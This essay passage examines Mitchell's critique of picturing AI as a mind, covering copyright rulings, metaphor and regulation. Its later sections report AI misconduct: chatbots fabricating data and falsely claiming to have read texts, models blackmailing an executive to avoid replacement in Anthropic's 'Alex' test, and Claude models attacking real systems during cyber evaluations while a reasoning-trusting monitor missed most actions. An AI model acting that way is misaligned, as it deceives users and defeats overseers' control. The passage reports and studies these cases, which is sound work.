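Mitchell argues that the metaphor also affects research. If researchers think of an LLM as an individual mind, it seems natural to give it an IQ test or personality questionnaire, or to use it in place of human volunteers in psychology experiments. Such tests rest on assumptions about people. For example, a high score on a professional exam is informative partly because candidates have not memorised thousands of books and large parts of the internet.

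Convenience may explain part of the practice, since human tests already exist and come with human scores for comparison. Umang Bhatt and his coauthors make a similar complaint about measuring AI against people in an August 2026 *Science* article, which CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports on. They argue that the idea of human-like intelligence still influences discussions of AGI and superintelligence, years after researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark.

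### Training as reading

Mitchell's legal example is the dispute over whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Their main defence in the United States is fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose;
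- the nature of the original work;
- how much of it the user copied;
- the effect on the market for the original.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended AI training by comparing it with his own reading. "If everything is just copyright, then I shouldn't be reading textbooks," he said, in a passage Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review. She replied that nobody could make this argument about Google's Gemini if they thought of it as a library instead of a version of a person. In her TLS review, she writes that a mind doesn't infringe copyright by reading a book and thinking about it, but a library does by hosting illegal copies.

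Whether a system resembles a mind or a library does not settle whether the copying was lawful. A person who photocopies a textbook to read it may infringe copyright, while Google scanned whole libraries for its Google Books search tool and won in court. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the tool had a different purpose from reading and could even lead people to buy the books.

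### What the judges made of the comparison

Two federal judges in California considered the comparison with human learners within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors had sued the developer of the chatbot Claude. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes the order, in which the judge attributes the comparison to the plaintiffs. They had argued that training an LLM on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it.

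Judge William Alsup used the comparison against the authors. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote. He likened Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reports that he called the use "transformative — spectacularly so". He was willing to assume that the models had memorised the books, because the authors had not alleged that Claude's output infringed their copyright.

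The authors also feared that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce competition, and that copyright law does not protect authors from competition of that kind.

But the comparison did not protect Anthropic from the rest of the case. The company had bought and scanned some books, which Alsup considered fair, but it had also downloaded pirated copies to build a permanent central library. He ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and ordered a trial. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) quotes him as writing that buying a book later "will not absolve it of liability for the theft". Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, so its largest cost came from how it had obtained books rather than from what its models learned from them. *AI Training Fair Use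 Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the approval of the settlement to July 2026.

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. His order calls the schoolchildren comparison "inapt". A child who learns to write well adds one more writer, whereas a person with an LLM could generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

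Chhabria's main concern was "market dilution", the possibility that a flood of machine-written books could reduce sales of human-written ones even if no passage was copied. He expected this to make training on copyrighted works illegal in most cases. But he ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had not presented enough evidence of such harm (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025).

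Alsup accepted the metaphor and Chhabria rejected it, but both found the training fair on the evidence before them, so the metaphor did not determine who won. It mattered more to Alsup's reasoning about market harm, where he used it to dismiss the worry about competing books. With better evidence of lost sales, the two approaches could produce opposite results, which would best support Mitchell's claim that metaphors affect the law.

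The US Copyright Office had taken a position between the two in a report published a month earlier. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the office expected some kinds of training to qualify as fair use and others not to, depending on factors such as how the developer had acquired the works, what the model did and how it affected markets. The office also rejected the argument that training is automatically transformative because it resembles human learning, noting that even a student could not rely on fair use to copy all the books in a library.

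The first appeals court to rule on AI training did not use the comparison. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters' service, Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. ROSS's contractors used thousands of these headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos. The finished engine only returned passages from public judgments and did not generate text.

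On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS argued that it never showed the headnotes to its users. Brinsa recounts that the judges considered the purpose of the product, not only the training step, and that this purpose was to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw did. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free judgments, but the headnotes were quicker to use.

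Since ROSS's engine was not generative, the ruling does not decide the cases about chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in those cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

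A blogger at IGC Publishing complained that neither Mitchell nor the legal scholar and linguist she cited had offered another framework for copyright. The blogger had previously argued that an AI system answering from freely available web pages was little different from a person doing so, but acknowledged after reading the column that this argument presupposed a mind. The complaint about the missing framework is accurate but not very damaging. In fair use cases, judges already consider questions about purpose, copying and markets, which they can answer without deciding what an LLM is most like.

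### Summerfield's case for minds, and Barak's case against metaphors

The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield rejects the premise that "mind" is only a metaphor when applied to AI. In his book *These Strange New Minds*, which Mitchell reviewed for the TLS, he argues that we can learn meaning in two ways. People learn from perception that a spider sits at the centre of a web, and from language that the word "spider" goes with "web". A model trained only on text can learn only in the second way, so its thinking will be very different from ours, but he sees no reason to deny that it thinks. He proposes a "Duck Test": if something swims and quacks like a duck, we should assume it probably is one.

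Mitchell agrees that LLMs have captured something of the meaning of language from the way words occur together. The word "bill", for instance, means one thing near "beak" and another near "plumber". But she thinks the Duck Test is unreliable for anything that converses, because people also felt ELIZA understood them. She adds that LLMs arguably lack a sense of self, motivations, feelings and memories of their own experiences.

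She also accuses Summerfield of conflating whether any machine could have a mind with whether today's LLMs do. A person can think that a machine could have a mind but that today's LLMs don't, without believing that biological minds are special, the view he attributes to such critics.

Her comparison with libraries is less convincing. Summerfield writes that the major language models know far more than any living person, and Mitchell objects that it would be odd to say this of the Library of Congress. It would be, but a library, unlike an LLM, cannot answer questions about its books. Her list of attributes that LLMs lack does not refute him either, since he already grants that these minds are unlike ours. They disagree about which attributes a mind must have, and Summerfield acknowledges that such terms have no agreed definitions.

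Barak distrusts the comparisons on both sides. He regards modern AI as fundamentally new and is suspicious of any article that argues it will certainly have some effect because it is just like something else. His example of how a comparison can mislead is the word "computer", which originally meant a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers eliminated that job, but this was a tiny part of their influence.

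He uses metaphors himself, and checks what follows from them. He considers human learning a better model for neural networks than conventional statistics is. If networks learned much as people do, they should, like pupils, benefit greatly from starting with easy material and moving on to harder material, but he had seen no convincing demonstration of this.

Barak recommends comparing only a particular *aspect* of AI to something else. By that standard, Alsup's comparison might describe how a model learns from books, but it would not extend to how many books people can then produce with the model, which was Chhabria's objection.

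## Risk, regulation and public opinion, 2025 to 2026

Mitchell's last column, *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, applies her criticism of the AI-as-mind metaphor to chatbots that fabricate, flatter and threaten. It begins with a colleague of hers asking Anthropic's Claude to collect data from a website. Claude wrote a program to download the data and returned a perfectly formatted result, but it had invented every figure. A Chinese partner journal of *Science* published a translation of the column, *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* (Mitchell, 2025).

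In another case, a writer gave ChatGPT links to several of her pieces and asked which she should send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised each one, assured her that it had read every word, and quoted sentences that appeared in none of them. When she challenged it, it replied that it could not read the pieces and had only pretended to.

Her third example is a test in which Anthropic instructed models to play "Alex", an AI system that reads a fictional company's email and has the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company planned to replace Alex with a system that suited its new global outlook, and that the chief executive was having an affair. Mitchell reports that the reasoning models threatened him in almost every test. One model set out the conflict between its goal and the company's in its chain of thought, then sent him a veiled threat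 signed "Alex". In related scenarios, models lied, cheated and took actions that would have killed someone.

### Role-play and human feedback

Mitchell, who doubts that LLMs have motives or a sense of self, offers a simpler explanation with two parts, the first of which is role-play. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can continue a text as many different characters, and the prompt largely determines which one. Anthropic advises customers who want a financial analysis to tell Claude that it is the chief financial officer of a fast-growing software company. Mitchell suggests that such a prompt may steer the model towards the relevant part of what it has learned.

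The Alex prompt specified a character, a goal and a threat to that goal, and the emails contained material for blackmail. Science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so the model had many examples to draw on. In this setting, a reasoning model's chain of thought becomes a plausible account of what Alex would be thinking. Anthropic acknowledged that its prompt also packed many important facts closely together, which may have made the model more likely to use all of them. The company compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on the wall in the first act of a play should go off later.

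The second part is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer, which tend to be polite, encouraging and in line with their own opinions. As a result, models learn to flatter users and agree with their mistakes, and sometimes to invent a result instead of reporting that the task failed.

The Alex test cannot confirm the role-play account, because the prompt supplied the role, the goal and the opportunity together. A model with a stable tendency to protect itself might have sent the same email. Mitchell's explanation has the advantage of requiring fewer assumptions and predicting that the behaviour will change when the cues do.

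Mitchell still saw risks in the behaviour. Fabricated references had already reached academic papers, court rulings, news articles and a White House report, and these were only the known cases. Flattery can reinforce false beliefs and may worsen mental health problems. Blackmail had occurred only in tests, but companies were developing agents that act on their own in the real world. A threatening email from such an agent would do the same damage whether or not the system had anything like a wish to survive.

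Mitchell saw no effective technical fix, and she agreed with researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. She wanted AI systems to remain under human control and supervision. She expected this to conflict with companies' commercial interests and with American politics, where industrial competitiveness, which she noted was also Alex's goal, took priority over regulation.

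### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic's findings in July 2026 were a harder test of the role-play account. After reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, the company found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). Each model had been asked to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

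| Model | What its reasoning stated about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite growing evidence against this | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed |
| An internal research model | Simulated at first, and later real | Stopped once it had concluded that the target was real |

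Anthropic's first interpretation was close to Mitchell's. In the company's view, the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that claim. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, but no others of similar severity. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its new diagnosis was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

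Both terms come from human psychology, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Their best evidence does not depend on resolving this disagreement. They reran parts of the incidents with altered inputs and compared what the models did, much as Mitchell had recommended in 2023.

Most of this evidence concerns Mythos 5. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies labelled 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement at only about 1% of its steps. For example, it described the security companies' scanners that installed its software as scripted actors in the exercise.

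Role-play explains much of this. The prompt cast the model as an attacker in a fictional scenario, and the model then interpreted almost everything it encountered as part of the story. This explanation also fits what the researchers call a "momentum effect". A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. An LLM continues the text in its context, and after hours of attacking, most of that text described an attack.

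But the fiction did not fully determine the model's behavior. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, making the internet look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. If it had been attacking only because its role took place in a simulation, making the simulation less convincing should have reduced the attacks. Telling it directly that the system was on the public internet did stop it from following its original plan, but in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

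A British case is even harder to explain as innocent play-acting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

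Role-play also does not explain why different models behave so differently in the same role. In Anthropic's recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and the models correctly believed their surroundings were simulated. All the models faced the same kind of scenario, so the differences between them most likely come from training.

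Anthropic's description of that training resembles the second part of Mitchell's explanation. The company made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks it could not complete legitimately, and on these it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and lost reward for asking users unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so it became the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic now regards leaving out these tasks as a mistake. People's preference for a more usable model may have helped to produce one that kept working when it should have stopped.

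Anthropic also suspects that training on flawed tasks, which a model can complete by breaking the rules, is a cause. Mitchell's column does not discuss this possibility. Anthropic's researchers simulated a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight regular Claude models they tested attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs.

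Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that a model had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide its actions. The harm did not require the motives found in rogue-AI stories, but it did depend on a lack of supervision. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything. One of the company's monitoring systems, itself a language model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the statements that the environment was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. The human supervision that Mitchell recommends would therefore have to rely on what a system does as well as the reasons it gives.

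### Product rules and limits on computing power

In The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that how people picture AI affects how they want to regulate it. If they see it as a new tool, they might want its uses regulated the way medical devices or car designs are. If they see it as an agent that may go "rogue", they will want more aggressive rules, such as limits on the computing power that developers use for training.

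Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, supports the general claim that metaphors matter to policy. His review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns that each highlights. He describes their influence at five stages, from which inventions attract investment to how judges apply the law. For over a decade, for example, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This framing strengthened the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

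Maas's example of chatbot liability is closer to Mitchell's concerns. US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If courts compare a chatbot to a search engine, its developer might get some of this protection. If they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the developer could be liable for its falsehoods.

Metaphors and other ways of framing a technology do not always have the intended effect. According to one account Maas cites, emphasizing the gruesome injuries that weapons cause helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but was less successful in campaigns against "killer robots". Maas recommends asking which features of AI a comparison brings out, which it hides, and what follows for regulation, rather than looking for one correct metaphor.

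Applying these questions to Mitchell's two options shows a weakness in the tool metaphor. Maas notes that product safety law can miss risks that arise while a system is still in development. The incidents at Anthropic, for example, happened in tests that the company runs before releasing a model. But product rules can also be stricter than those most AI developers face. Regulators can keep a medical device off the market until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe.

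The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for AI systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and medical devices, and separate rules for general-purpose models. It treats the sensitive systems much as other EU laws treat potentially dangerous products, and providers must check that a system meets the requirements before they sell it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

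This threshold identifies the models that need closer attention because of risks that include harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not limit how much computing power anyone may use. A legislator can support such a rule without thinking that AI has a humanlike drive for power, so the link between metaphor and policy is weaker than Mitchell's contrast implies.

The stronger, practical objection to computing thresholds is that they can become outdated as technology advances. Maas recalls that the fixed threshold the United States used in the 1990s to control exports of "high-performance computers" treated the technology as far too static. The AI Act reduces this problem by allowing the European Commission to update its threshold.

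People can reject the picture of AI as an agent without expecting its effects to be modest, though Mitchell's contrast could suggest otherwise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", but they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their label describes what kind of thing AI is and leaves room for very large effects.

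Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart views of AI on two axes. One is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow this down, such as the time people and organisations need to change. Many chief executives of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, since they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and his coauthors take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

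Their policy ideas do not fit neatly under either of Mitchell's metaphors. They want major institutional reforms and a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Resilience would help against a rogue agent, a faulty tool or a person misusing a tool, so governments can invest in it before anyone settles which metaphor is right.

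### Experiments on wording

Political debates make it hard to tell whether a metaphor changes people's views, because people may choose the metaphor that suits a policy they already support. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the wording at random. The best-known example, which Maas discusses, is a 2011 study about crime. People who read a description of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend stronger law enforcement, while those who read about a "virus" put more emphasis on measures resembling public health policy. Most people in both groups chose law enforcement, but the majority was larger in the "beast" group.

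Research on AI has produced clearer evidence about beliefs than about policy. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three short videos presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far LLMs had mental capacities such as forming intentions and remembering. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. A follow-up with 604 people found the same effect on beliefs, but a less straightforward effect on how much people relied on an LLM's answers to factual questions.

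This supports Mitchell's view that describing AI as a companion encourages people to see a mind in it. It also suggests that changing people's beliefs about AI does not directly change their behaviour, even behaviour as closely related as trusting its answers. Support for a law is less closely related to those beliefs. People may oppose limits on computing power even if they think a chatbot has intentions, or want strict safety rules even if they consider it a mere machine.

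The metaphors people come up with themselves are also related to their attitudes. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for metaphors for AI and collected more than 12,000 responses over 12 months in 2023 and 2024. They identified 20 common metaphors and used language models to score the responses for warmth, competence and human-likeness. Over the year, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%.

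The metaphors and scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to adopt it. That is a substantial relationship for answers to an open question, but the metaphors were not assigned at random, so people who already trusted AI may have chosen warmer ones.

The same problem affects the evidence on policymakers. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers tend to define AI by humanlike performance, whereas AI researchers more often define it by technical function. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' definitions might direct their attention towards future threats. Policymakers who were already concerned about such threats may also have preferred definitions that included them.
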